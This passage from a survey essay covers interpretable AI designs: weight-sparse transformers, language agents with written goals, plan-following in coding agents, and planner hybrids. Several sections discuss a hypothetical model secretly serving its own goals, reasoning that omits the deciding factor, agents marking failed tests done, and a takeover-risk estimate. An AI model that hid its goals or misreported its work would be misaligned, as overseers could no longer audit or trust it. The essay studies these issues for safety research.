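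A stricter design needs more compute to reach the same capability. Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, put a bottleneck inside every block of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between words, and an MLP layer, which processes the information at each word. In their design, each MLP layer receives only a few features from a very large fixed set, so it can't act on anything outside that selection. A version with 1.3 billion parameters needed 20 billion training tokens (words or pieces of words) to match an ordinary model trained on 3 billion, and each token took about 1.2 times as long to process.

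Mack and colleagues estimate that training takes 8 to 14 times as much compute in total as it does for an ordinary model. If the compute needed to reach a given capability halves every 8 months, that is a delay of 24 to 30 months. The design still leaves the attention layers unrestricted, because a bottleneck there made the features harder to interpret. The features also start out unlabeled, so someone has to work out what each one represents.

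### Transformers with most connections removed

A reader has to understand how features affect each other as well as what each one represents. In an ordinary network, each neuron helps represent many concepts and connects to nearly every neuron in the next layer. Even with a perfect list of features, their interactions would be hard to follow. The research series Transformer Circuits Thread describes "interference weights", which can appear to link two features strongly even though they never interact on real text.

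In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be exactly zero. A weight is the strength of one connection, so setting it to zero in effect cuts the connection. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. They began with all the weights in use and reduced the number they kept over roughly the first half of training. A weight set to zero could return if a later step made it large enough. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

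Gao and colleagues then wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. In one, the model has to close quoted text with a single or double quotation mark, depending on which opened it. To find the part of the network responsible for a task, they gave every neuron and internal channel an on-off switch. Switching one off froze it at its average value, so it no longer carried information about the current text. They used an optimisation program to search for the smallest set of parts that had to stay on for the model to reach a loss of 0.15 on the task, or a probability of about 86% for the right continuation. Those parts and the connections between them make up the circuit.

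At any given level of task performance, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well overall. Switching off everything outside a circuit preserved performance on its task, while switching off only the circuit severely reduced that performance.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron becomes active at any opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double. A later attention layer uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the place where the quotation needs closing.

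Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the text so far, and checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. This average shrinks as the text gets longer, so Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would treat a long nested list as a simple one. It did, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Their correct prediction of a failure nobody had yet seen is good evidence that they understood something real about the circuit.

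### What the missing connections cost

Gao and colleagues plot circuit size against how well each model predicts code. Allowing fewer nonzero weights in a model of fixed size makes its circuits smaller and its predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights does better on both, because its connections can go in more places and spread over more neurons. More training text improves the predictions but usually makes the circuits larger. The researchers also found it difficult to keep circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights.

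A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as an ordinary model of similar ability, both to train and to run. That amounts to a delay of about four and a half to six and a half years. Some of the extra computing comes from training methods that could improve, which for example tend to leave many neurons permanently inactive, but much of it comes from hardware. AI chips are designed to multiply solid blocks of numbers, and a sparse model's scattered nonzero weights waste most of each block. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second with its block-multiplying circuits and about 60 trillion with the rest of the chip. Gao and colleagues think that even specially designed hardware could not fully remove this disadvantage, and that sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

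In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls the expense a "terrible cost" and describes having to train a special model as a drawback to accept for the sake of clean circuits. The expense would matter less if a small sparse model could help people read an ordinary one. To try this, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' internal states at every layer. They trained the bridges and the sparse model so that a computation could begin in one model and finish in the other with little loss of accuracy.

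The researchers could then make a change in the sparse model, where they understood it, and transfer it to the dense model over the bridge. In one trial, the text began with a double quotation mark. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of mark to "single" and transferred the change, and the dense model became much more likely to close with a single mark. A second trial, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. The method is promising but far from proven, because both trials used models with only four layers.

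Ordinary models may also become easier to read. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons in ordinary language models give descriptions as compact as those from sparse autoencoders, a popular but compute-intensive tool that trains a second network to pick out features. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, also aim to find circuits in existing models without the heavy extra computing. If these methods become good enough, fewer developers will have a reason to build models that are readable from the start.

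### Whether the circuits show what the model does

A small circuit is useful to an auditor only if the full model works the same way. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained similar models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the main result. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks and a weaker, less consistent advantage on the third. But the method for finding circuits could produce misleading ones.

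In one experiment, Drori searched for a circuit that would continue a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's, a task the model had no reason to have learned. The search still found a circuit of about 30 parts that was right more than 95% of the time, compared with about 10 parts for the sensible task of choosing "he" or "she". By selecting which parts to switch off, the search had in effect built a new program from pieces of the model.

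Another experiment used sentences with two names, where the correct pronoun matched the first name. In all the sentences Drori used for the search, the two people were of opposite sexes, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun opposite to the second name. Many of the circuits failed almost completely when both people were of the same sex, so they seem to have used this method. The full model was right on about 81% of those sentences, so it must have used a different one.

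Drori concludes that the search method is flawed, but doesn't claim that sparse training is. Part of the problem may come from Drori's choice to set switched-off parts to zero, which gave smaller circuits than setting them to their average. Using averages might have given more faithful circuits, but those circuits would have needed about 100 parts just to match a pronoun to a name. A search rewarded only for small circuits and good scores may produce a neat explanation of a program the model doesn't run. A chain of thought that reads well but omits the deciding factor poses the same danger.

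Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, study one weight at a time across ordinary text. They set a weight to zero and record where the model's predictions change most. A language model then writes a short test to describe those places, such as "the current word is import or from". Next, they restore the weight only where the test is true. If the test is good, this should repair at least 75% of the damage, and restoring the weight everywhere else should repair no more than 25%. The test must also be true for no more than half of the text, which rules out tests that are true almost everywhere.

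They repeated the check on ten new samples of text and counted only weights that passed reliably:

| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's ordinary model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a small ordinary model | 0.4% |

Sparse training therefore makes a large difference, and the share of weights with a reliable description rises to about a quarter among the sparse models' most influential weights. Most of the nonzero weights still have no reliable description. Some of them may have a clear function that a short test on nearby words can't express, so the true share could be higher. Changing the language model that writes the tests shifts the results by up to 30 percentage points on a less strict measure, but it doesn't change the ranking of the four models. The descriptions cover only when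 a weight matters, because Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim did not try to explain what it computes.

### From a readable circuit to a readable goal

The quotation-mark circuit, which chooses between two punctuation marks, is one of the most clearly explained parts of any language model. Gao and colleagues worked through three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's time. In a comment on *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (leogao, 2025), the Alignment Forum post announcing the work, Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale, since the machinery behind a model's high-level goals and principles presumably involves far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

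Neural networks are hard to read partly because of their size, and partly because their channels aren't labelled as facts or goals. In STRIPS, "robot in room 2" sits on a stack that the program treats as a list of goals, so a reader knows it is a goal. In a neural network, the signal for "inside a nested list" represents a fact about the text, but a signal for a goal would look much the same. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to change the circumstances and see whether the model found another route to the same result, as the delivery robot did when it took the ramp because the lift had broken down.

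A goal also has to last through many steps and coordinate quite different actions. The descriptions in the single-weight study rarely involve more than two or three neighbouring words, and none describes tracking anything over a longer passage. The weights may still belong to larger circuits that do this, but nobody could find a goal by reading the descriptions one by one. VIPER's tree is fully readable but has a similar gap. It might contain the rule "if the ball is above the paddle, move up", but the aim of winning the point appears nowhere in it.

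Gao and colleagues acknowledge that more capable models may do complex things that have no simple description, which would support Sutton's remark about the contents of minds. They suggest aiming for a partial reading, by training a sparse model and its bridges only on situations that matter for safety, such as deception or goal-seeking, and using it to examine that part of an ordinary model's behaviour. This would require far fewer resources than making the whole model sparse, but an auditor would have to trust that the bridges preserved the meaning between the two models and that the chosen situations included the one in which the agent did harm.

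## Language agents with goals written in plain words, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 developers began to build language agents, programs that keep their goals in ordinary text and call a language model to read them. Because the goals are stored outside the neural network, a reader doesn't have to search the network to find them. Language agents resemble the belief-desire-intention agents of the 1980s, except that a model writes the plans, so nobody has to supply a library of them. They are easy to build and can attempt a very wide range of tasks, but it is harder to establish how far the stored text controls what they do.

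### How a language agent works

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, illustrate the design with a 2023 experiment by Park and colleagues, who filled a simulated town called Smallville with such agents. Each agent begins with a short text that gives its occupation, relationships and goals. The scaffold then works through roughly these steps:

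1. It records what the agent observes as plain sentences in a file called the memory stream.
2. It has the model score the memories for importance and pick out the ones relevant to the current situation.
3. It sometimes asks the model for general conclusions, for instance about what the agent values, and stores those as well.
4. It gives the model the selected memories and asks for a plan for the day, which goes into the same file.
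5. It has the model act on the plan, and revise it when something unexpected happens.

One resident, Sam Moore, started the day with the goal of running in a local election and spent it asking people to vote for him. By evening, other residents were discussing his chances.

The model stores no memories between calls, so anything the agent has to remember must be in the file. A reader can open the file and find Sam's goal, his plan and the events that led him to change it. If a developer changed Sam's goal from the election to opening a bakery, he would presumably spend his day differently, so the design seems likely to pass the editing test for legibility. The selection of memories is harder to inspect, because the model scores each one without giving a reason, and a memory with a low score may never reach the planning step.

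### Common sense without typing it in

The scaffold contains almost no knowledge of the world. Cyc's staff had to type in the kind of facts that Sam's agent needed, such as that candidates want votes and that talking to people can persuade them. A language model has learned most of these facts from text, which removes much of the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini show the difference with a robot that researchers tried to train to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones. The researchers rewarded the robot for the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to flip the brick over instead. The developer of a language agent would write "put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos" and rely on the model to distinguish stacking a brick from flipping it over.

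An auditor can read a language agent's goal and plan, but has to trust the assumptions about the world that connect them. Cyc held this kind of knowledge in readable assertions, while a language agent holds it in the model's weights, where nobody can read it. When MYCIN gave bad advice about cholera, its builders could confirm that none of its rules mentioned replacing fluids. If a language agent made a similar mistake, its developers could add a sentence to its instructions, but they couldn't look up the assumptions behind the mistake.

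### The argument that readable goals are safer

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents reduce three problems that make trained systems hard to align with what people want. The Lego robot illustrates the first, a reward that fails to capture the designer's intention. The second arises when an agent learns the wrong goal from a correct reward. In one experiment, an agent learned to open chests with keys in a setting with many chests and few keys. When researchers moved it to a setting with many keys and few chests, it kept collecting keys it didn't need. A language agent with the written goal of opening chests can work out that spare keys are useless.

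The third problem is that nobody can read a trained network's reasons. A language agent's goals and plans are sentences, so people can check them for signs that the agent is seeking power, and a weaker AI system could do much of the checking.

They then put numbers on the benefit, starting from Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that human-level AI would bring about a 10% chance of catastrophe through loss of control. Carlsmith multiplied four probabilities:

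0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.10

The first is the chance that safe systems are much harder to build than equally capable unsafe ones, and the second is the chance that some systems meet conditions that make them seek power. The third is the chance that these systems permanently disempower humanity, and the fourth is the chance that this would be an existential catastrophe. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think language agents make the first and third "very substantially" less likely and the second "moderately" less likely. If "very substantially" means dividing by ten and "moderately" means dividing by two, the total falls to 0.05%. If they mean cuts of a half and a quarter, it falls to 1.9%. The estimated risk therefore falls by a factor of 5 to 200, depending on the numbers assigned to the two terms. Neither estimate uses measurements of actual agents.

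The estimate also assumes that people will choose to build language agents. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expect them to, partly because they think these agents are more capable than the alternatives, which would make the capability tax negative. They acknowledge that language agents may struggle with tasks that take know-how or experimentation, which would give developers a reason to return to reinforcement learning. A commenter on the forum version of their paper notes that people plan with a great deal of knowledge they have never put into words, and asks how well an agent can compete if its beliefs and desires have to be in text.

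### When the model acts on something else

The words in an agent's goal file may not mean what they appear to mean. For example, someone could build an agent that stores the opposite of every task and reverses it again before acting. An auditor could still recover the real tasks by reading the scaffold's code. Auditing would be harder if the file stated the task plainly but the model acted on something else.

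Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider an imaginary future model, GPT-10, that has developed goals of its own. Asked to plan a Valentine's Day party, it might write a plan that secretly serves those goals. They think this would be very difficult, for three reasons:

- Nobody tells the model that its answers control an agent, so it has no incentive to mislead and doesn't know which answers would be useful to it.
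- Its weights don't change while the agent runs, so a scheme lasting several days would have to be written into the agent's memory.
- Anything in that memory is open to inspection.

The first reason no longer fits the most widely used agents. A coding agent's instructions normally describe the job and the tools, and the model issues commands and sees their results, so it has plenty of evidence that it is controlling something. The other two reasons count more against an elaborate scheme than against a steady bias. A model that slightly favours one caterer can do so consistently without notes, because every call uses the same weights. Each party plan would look reasonable, and someone would have to compare many of them to see the pattern.

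They also discuss experiments by Turpin and colleagues, in which models reached an answer because of a biased prompt and wrote a justification that never mentioned the bias. They reply that language agents would not receive biased prompts, and that GPT-4 did not make the same mistakes when they tried similar prompts on it. The first point is doubtful for any agent that reads emails or web pages written by strangers. The second is less convincing now, given how often newer models still leave a decisive hint out of their reasoning.

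Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest two precautions. A trusted older model could grade every plan for danger before the agent acts, and developers could improve agents by adding memory and tools while keeping the underlying model at about GPT-4's level. The industry has done nearly the opposite of the second, using much stronger models and, in some cases, much simpler scaffolds.

### Conjecture's plan to emulate human thinking

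In 2023, the AI company Conjecture proposed a stricter kind of legibility called cognitive emulation. A system would reproduce the steps of human reasoning, without copying the brain, using parts that engineers understand. If it played chess well, it would do so for the reasons a strong human player does. Its builders would keep track of every part that works for unknown reasons, which Conjecture calls "Magic". Some Magic would remain, but the builders would keep it to a minimum.

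Staying close to human reasoning is meant to limit what the system can do. If it thinks as a person does, its abilities should stay within a familiar range and its failures should resemble human ones, so that existing laws and institutions can cope with it. One commenter replied that people are not very good at making human organisations safe either, and pointed to the companies racing to build AI.

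Conjecture openly described its approach as a slower path to general AI. It drew a comparison with chess, where Deep Blue needed a lot of custom human work and was far weaker than AlphaZero, which is in some ways a simpler program. Conjecture withheld most technical details because, it said, other developers were racing to build the most powerful systems they could.

Leahy and Alfour (2024) gave more detail in *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, which sets out a plan in five phases. The first is a hosting platform called Tactics, and the second is CTAC, a programming language in which calls to a language model are ordinary instructions. In the third phase, developers would combine many small programs into large systems that people can still follow. In the fourth, they would teach a model one piece of knowledge at a time and check what it had learned from each.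 The fifth phase is cognitive emulation itself.

Leahy and Alfour's model for the third phase is Voyager, a 2023 agent in which GPT-4 plays Minecraft by writing short JavaScript programs. Voyager saves each working program as a skill and builds later skills out of earlier ones, so people can read what it learns as code. Leahy and Alfour looked through the skills from one run. Some were sensible, such as "craftChest", but others were as narrow as "mineFiveCoalOresV2". As with XCON's rules, each skill is easy to read, but a growing collection can become hard to manage. Voyager also writes its skills itself, so clutter can build up much faster than people can tidy it.

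By the end of 2024 people could try out the platform and the language, which Leahy and Alfour called an "early proof of concept". The fourth phase would ideally use a model that learned patterns of language before it learned any facts, but they could not afford to train one. They reported significant progress in internal research but gave no test scores or comparison with an ordinary agent, so the roadmap doesn't show whether cognitive emulation would reduce an agent's capability slightly or severely.

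### Minimal loops and larger scaffolds on coding tasks

Programming provides much better evidence of how much capability agents lose by being legible. SWE-bench gives an agent a real bug report from an open-source project and checks whether its code changes fix the problem. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 such tasks that people have checked for fairness.

*Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) separates systems whose workflow people wrote in advance from those whose workflow emerges as the model runs. Agentless, a system of the first kind, always locates the fault, writes a repair and validates it, in that order, so an auditor knows what each stage is for before reading the model's output.

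mini-SWE-agent is close to the opposite extreme. Its core is about 100 lines of Python, and *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (2025) describes how it runs. The program sends the conversation so far to the model, finds a shell command in the reply, runs it, adds the output to the conversation, and repeats this until the task is complete. It has no goal stack and no separate memory. The conversation is a full record of the agent's commands and their results, but it contains only those reasons that the model happened to write down.

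Three sources allow comparisons of different scaffolds on the same model. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects scores on SWE-bench Verified. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) uses the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) uses a newer set of 642 tasks.

| Model | Test | mini-SWE-agent | Best other scaffold | Difference (points) |
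|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Verified | 52.8% | 63.7% | 10.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Verified | 64.9% | 72.7% | 7.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Verified | 74.2% | 76.2% | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | Lite | 56.0% | 57.3% | 1.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | Pro V2 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 1.0 |
| Kimi K3 | Pro V2 | 97.5% | 97.7% | 0.2 |
| Inkling | Pro V2 | 89.9% | 91.6% | 1.7 |

A larger scaffold raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by about 11 points but adds very little for recent models. On 642 tasks, chance alone can move a score near 96% by about 1.5 points in either direction, so the results for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 show no clear difference between scaffolds. Scores this close to the maximum also leave little room for a difference. The choice of scaffold still matters for Inkling, the weakest of the three models on that test, which scored 84.1% in a third scaffold, 7.5 points below its best.

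Neither side is clearly cheaper. With GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Lite, mini-SWE-agent cost 15% less in total than SPELL, a system in which the model programs its own control flow. Their scores were statistically indistinguishable. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, mini-SWE-agent cost 19% more than SPELL but solved 44 of 80 tasks, while SPELL solved 36. *Live-SWE-agent* (2025) starts from the minimal loop and lets the model write extra tools as it works, which added very little to the cost and slightly reduced it in some cases with GPT-5.

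The minimal loop is cheap in absolute terms. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) ranks Claude Opus 5 first in September 2026, with 97.0% at $1.29 a task, and the top three models all ran in mini-SWE-agent. A year earlier, SWE-bench's developers reported that anyone could reproduce their GPT-5-mini result for $18, or less than four cents a task. They now use the minimal loop to compare models on equal terms, as does another coding benchmark, DeepSWE, according to Epoch AI.

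These figures need some care because a larger scaffold isn't necessarily more legible. Many of the additions are better editing tools or ways to shorten a long conversation, and outsiders can't always see how a vendor's scaffold works. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) avoids ranking designs by benchmark score because scores also reflect prompts, spending limits and other settings. The minimal loop also has a plan, since its instructions for these tasks include a recommended workflow in plain words, but no code makes the model follow it.

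*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, suggests that success rises steeply with the first few additions to a scaffold and then levels off, after which more work mainly improves safety and convenience. This is an intuition the study did not test, but the scores above fit it. For a strong model, then, adding structure has mostly stopped improving performance. It also seems to do little harm, so a developer who adds stages and checkpoints to make an agent auditable would probably lose a point or two at most on tasks like these.

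### Task lists and plan files

Coding agents in everyday use have brought back part of the goal stack. In Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, the model can write a list of tasks, mark one as in progress and check it off when it is done. Users can also ask for a written plan and approve it before the agent changes any code. Some teams keep the plan in a file alongside the code for use in the next session.

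The list shows what the agent is supposed to be working on and what remains. But in STRIPS the stack selected the next action, and a goal left the stack only when the program had checked that it was true. In a coding agent, the model decides when an item is finished, and it can mark a failed test as done or spend an hour on something that isn't on the list. The list is text that the model reads along with the rest of the conversation. It may strongly influence the model's behaviour, but researchers have to measure how strongly.

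### Do agents follow the plans they are given?

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, examined 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, the larger predecessor of mini-SWE-agent, with four different models. SWE-agent's standard instructions set out four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix the bug, and validate the fix. Liu and colleagues classified every action by phase and scored each run as

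compliance = (coverage × order × focus)^(1/3)

Coverage is the share of the planned phases that appear in the run. Order is the share that first appear in the right sequence. Focus is the number of planned phases divided by the number of phases that are either planned or present in the run, so it falls when the agent does things outside the plan. An agent that finds the code, changes it and submits the result without testing gets 0.5 for coverage, 0.5 for order and 1 for focus, which gives a score of 0.63.

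The models differed in how they followed the plan. Devstral-small, a small coding model, went through the phases in order but added others. GPT-5 mini tended to skip the reproduction test when the bug was easy, which is often sensible. DeepSeek-V3 rarely did anything outside the plan but left out parts of it, and DeepSeek-R1 followed it least.

The experiments in which Liu and colleagues edited the plan are the most useful for judging legibility. When they deleted the reproduction phase, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini still wrote reproduction tests, though less consistently than with no plan. The shortened plan did not forbid these tests, so the agents weren't disobeying it, but someone reading it would have misjudged what they would do. When another version told the agents to fix the bug before writing the test, Devstral-small often wrote the test first anyway. Both models seem to have learned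 a way of working in training that partly overrides the written plan.

Every model fixed fewer bugs without the plan. The two DeepSeek models lost the most, although they had followed the plan less closely than the others. A plan with a phase missing could lead to worse results than no plan, but DeepSeek-R1's results exaggerate this because it failed in hundreds of runs by producing badly formatted commands. Repeating the plan every five steps raised the success rate of all four models, which suggests that the plan influences them less as the conversation grows. Keeping a task list in view may help for the same reason.

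Agents don't follow their own plans very closely either. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three models write a plan and then carry it out in an ordinary loop. They counted a plan as kept if the agent performed all the plan's checkable steps in order, with any number of other actions in between. The agents kept 12% to 45% of their plans on household tasks in a text simulation, one set of web tasks and SWE-bench Verified, and 42% to 68% on another set of web tasks.

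In the household simulation, the agents kept 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, 5% to 21% of those with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones. Some decline is expected because each added step is another chance to fail, but the measured drop is steeper than this alone would produce. An agent with an 82% chance of carrying out each step properly would keep about 37% of five-step plans and 25% of seven-step plans.

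The exact percentages are uncertain because it can be hard to tell whether an agent has kept to a plan. Oota and colleagues gave two people the plan and the full list of actions from each of 100 runs and asked them to judge whether the actions followed the plan. The two judges' agreement was only 0.35, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The automatic check agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other.

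It was also hard to predict whether a plan would work by reading it in advance. A language model graded the household plans for quality, and its grades had almost no relation to success. Plans by DeepSeek-V4-Flash that scored 2.84 out of 3 led to success 48% of the time in the ordinary loop.

### Making the plan binding

Oota and colleagues then had the scaffold enforce the plan. In one version, the scaffold gives the model the steps of a fixed plan one at a time. In another, the model breaks the task into a tree of subgoals and the scaffold assigns each subgoal to a separate call, much as a goal stack would. The table lists the success rates.

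| Model and test | Free loop, no plan | Plan given as text | Fixed plan, enforced | Subgoals, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, household | 44% | 48% | 56% | 84% |
| Qwen3.6-35B, household | 54% | 54% | 55% | 71% |
| Gemma-4-26B, household | 11% | 15% | 52% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, SWE-bench Verified | 38% | 36% | 37% | 44% |
| Qwen3.6-35B, SWE-bench Verified | 18% | 22% | 30% | 33% |
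| Gemma-4-26B, SWE-bench Verified | 13% | 13% | 25% | 29% |

Giving the model a plan as text made little difference, while enforcing subgoals helped in every row, especially on longer tasks. A third version reached 92% on the household tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but it had several attempts at each task, trying a complete plan each time and keeping the best result. On one of the web tests, no version using DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved more than about 6% of tasks, and enforcing subgoals did not help.

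On these figures the more legible design is also the more capable one, which seems to conflict with the coding results, where structure hardly mattered. The most likely explanation is the strength of the models. Oota and colleagues used fairly small ones, and their free loop solved at best 38% of SWE-bench Verified. A larger DeepSeek V4 model solved 96.4% in mini-SWE-agent on Vals AI's list, though differences in budgets and prompts may account for some of that gap. An agent that already solves 96% of a test can't improve much on it with an enforced plan, and nobody has shown whether a plan would help it on tasks long enough to make it fail.

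Enforcement controls only the order in which the scaffold gives the model its subgoals. The model still decides how to pursue each one, for reasons that may not appear in the text. With enforced subgoals, DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded on 84% of the household tasks but completed every item of its plan on only 37%. In nearly half of all tasks, it therefore succeeded without finishing the plan, and an auditor who assumed that it had carried out the whole plan would have been wrong.

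## Hybrids that bind a language model to a readable plan, 2022 to 2026

Several research groups have built hybrids that restrict the language model more tightly than an enforced list of subgoals does. The model can propose anything, but the agent acts only on a plan, rule or program written in a formal language that ordinary software can run or check. People can read the plan, rule or program behind each action, though the model's reasons for proposing it may stay hidden in the network.

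SayCan, a robot system from 2022, used a language model to suggest the robot's next action and a separate trained network to filter out actions that wouldn't work in the current situation. Later hybrids replaced that network with parts that people can read.

### Translating a request into a planning problem

PDDL, the planning language that grew out of STRIPS, splits a task into two files. The domain file describes the possible actions, with their preconditions and effects. The problem file lists the objects, the starting facts and the goal. In the LLM+P system, a person writes the domain file once, and a language model writes a problem file for each new request. A classical planner then searches for a plan, and the model translates it into English.

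*LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the benefit with a stack of five blocks. When GPT-4 planned directly, it put block 3 on block 5, as the goal required. Two moves later it tried to put block 2 on block 5 as well, although each block can hold only one other. When GPT-4 wrote the problem file instead, the planner put block 2 on the table and finished using only legal moves.

The experiment covered 20 tasks in each of seven domains. The table counts valid plans of any length. GPT-4's prompt included one worked example in both conditions.

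| Domain | GPT-4 plans directly | LLM+P |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing cocktails | 0% | 100% |
| Moving objects between rooms | 50% | 100% |
| Rearranging blocks | 30% | 90% |
| Changing tyres | 15% | 90% |
| Storing crates | 25% | 85% |
| Building structures from blocks | 0% | 20% |
| Painting floor tiles | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 17% | 69% |

LLM+P, the more legible design, was about four times as successful. Most of its remaining failures came from faulty problem files. In the floor-tile tasks, for example, GPT-4 left out which tiles were next to each other, so the planner found no route between them. LLM+P solved no tasks in any domain without a sample problem file to copy.

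An auditor of LLM+P can check that the plan follows from the goal, the starting facts and the rules for every action. The planner can also find efficient plans. Asked to put away a mustard bottle and throw out a soup can, a real robot using LLM+P threw out the can on its way to the pantry, for a travel cost of 22. The figure was 31 for GPT-4's own plan, which was to go to the pantry first and come back for the can.

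### Proposing plans to a checker

In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argue that using a model only as a translator wastes much of the model's knowledge and limits the system to problems a planner can handle. In their LLM-Modulo design, the model proposes a complete plan and a set of critics tests it. For tasks in PDDL, the main critic is VAL, a program that checks each action's preconditions and applies its effects in turn, then checks whether the plan reached the goal. If the plan fails, a controller sends the model a bare rejection, a list of errors or a suggested repair, and the model generates another plan.

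A checker is sound if it never passes an invalid plan. Suppose the checker is sound and each proposed plan independently has a 30% chance of being valid. The chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.7^10, or 2.8%, so the loop succeeds about 97% of the time.

Now suppose that 10% of tasks are wrongly formalised, so that even a valid plan does the wrong thing. If f is the share of wrongly formalised tasks, p the chance that one proposal is right and n the number of attempts, then

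success = (1 − f) × (1 − (1 − p)^n)

Ten attempts now give 87.5% and twenty give 89.9%. No number of attempts can raise the success rate above 90%.

An unsound checker approves some invalid plans. If it passes one invalid plan in 20, the loop returns a correct plan within ten attempts about 88% of the time and an invalid one about 10% of the time. A sound checker would have rejected those invalid plans, and later attempts would usually have produced a correct one. In the few remaining cases, the loop would have reported that it had no plan rather than giving someone an invalid one to act on.

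Assuming that attempts are independent overestimates how many problems a model will solve. GPT-4 solved about 34% of a set of block problems on the first try. At that rate, 15 independent attempts would solve 99.8%, but Kambhampati and colleagues report 82% after 15 rounds, even though the model received feedback. Some problems are harder than others, so a model that fails a problem once is likely to fail it again. When the researchers disguised the names of the blocks and actions, the feedback loop solved only about 10% of the problems.

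They also warn against letting the model check its own work. In their tests on graph colouring, where connected points must have different colours, GPT-4 did worse when it checked its own answers than when nothing checked them, because it rejected correct ones.

Stronger models need fewer rounds. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) paired OpenAI's o1-preview with a checker and solved 98.2% of block problems that needed at least 20 steps within seven rounds. But the loop can't show that a task is impossible. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) found that o1 identified only 27% of unsolvable block problems as unsolvable. A checker would reject the false plans for the others, but after ten rejections nobody would know whether the task was impossible or just hard. A complete planner can settle the question by exhausting the possibilities, if it has enough time.

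### Frontier models against classical planners

Language models can now plan, contrary to earlier claims. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compared models and planners on 360 new tasks from eight domains. Some tasks had hundreds of blocks or needed more than 1,000 steps. The plan validator VAL checked every plan the models produced, and each planner had 30 minutes per task. The table includes models from the paper's 2026 update. In the disguised version of the tasks, random strings replaced all the meaningful names, which makes no difference to a classical planner.

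| System | Tasks solved (of 360) | Disguised tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning text shows that it often recognised four of the disguised domains, including the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, from their structure. In the four domains it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer tasks than before they were disguised, so familiarity explains little of its success.

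A developer who used only the best planner, Scorpion Maidu, would solve 11 fewer of the 360 tasks than with Gemini, a loss of about three percentage points. Checking Gemini's plans with VAL would lose no tasks, because its total of 245 counts only plans that passed VAL. Choosing the better of the two systems in each domain would solve 279 tasks, and VAL could check every plan. Gemini solved 44 of 45 tasks about making sandwiches for children, where Scorpion Maidu solved 23, but only 16 of 45 about planetary rovers, where Scorpion Maidu solved 31.

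The planners also needed far less hardware, typically solving tasks within seconds on one processor core, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics-processor memory. Planners also keep a clear advantage when a task requires the shortest possible plan, which this test did not.

A plan that passes VAL is valid, but the check doesn't show why the model chose it over other valid plans. A valid plan might still do something harmful that the domain file doesn't forbid. For instance, a delivery plan could leave a warehouse unlocked if nobody had included locks in the file.

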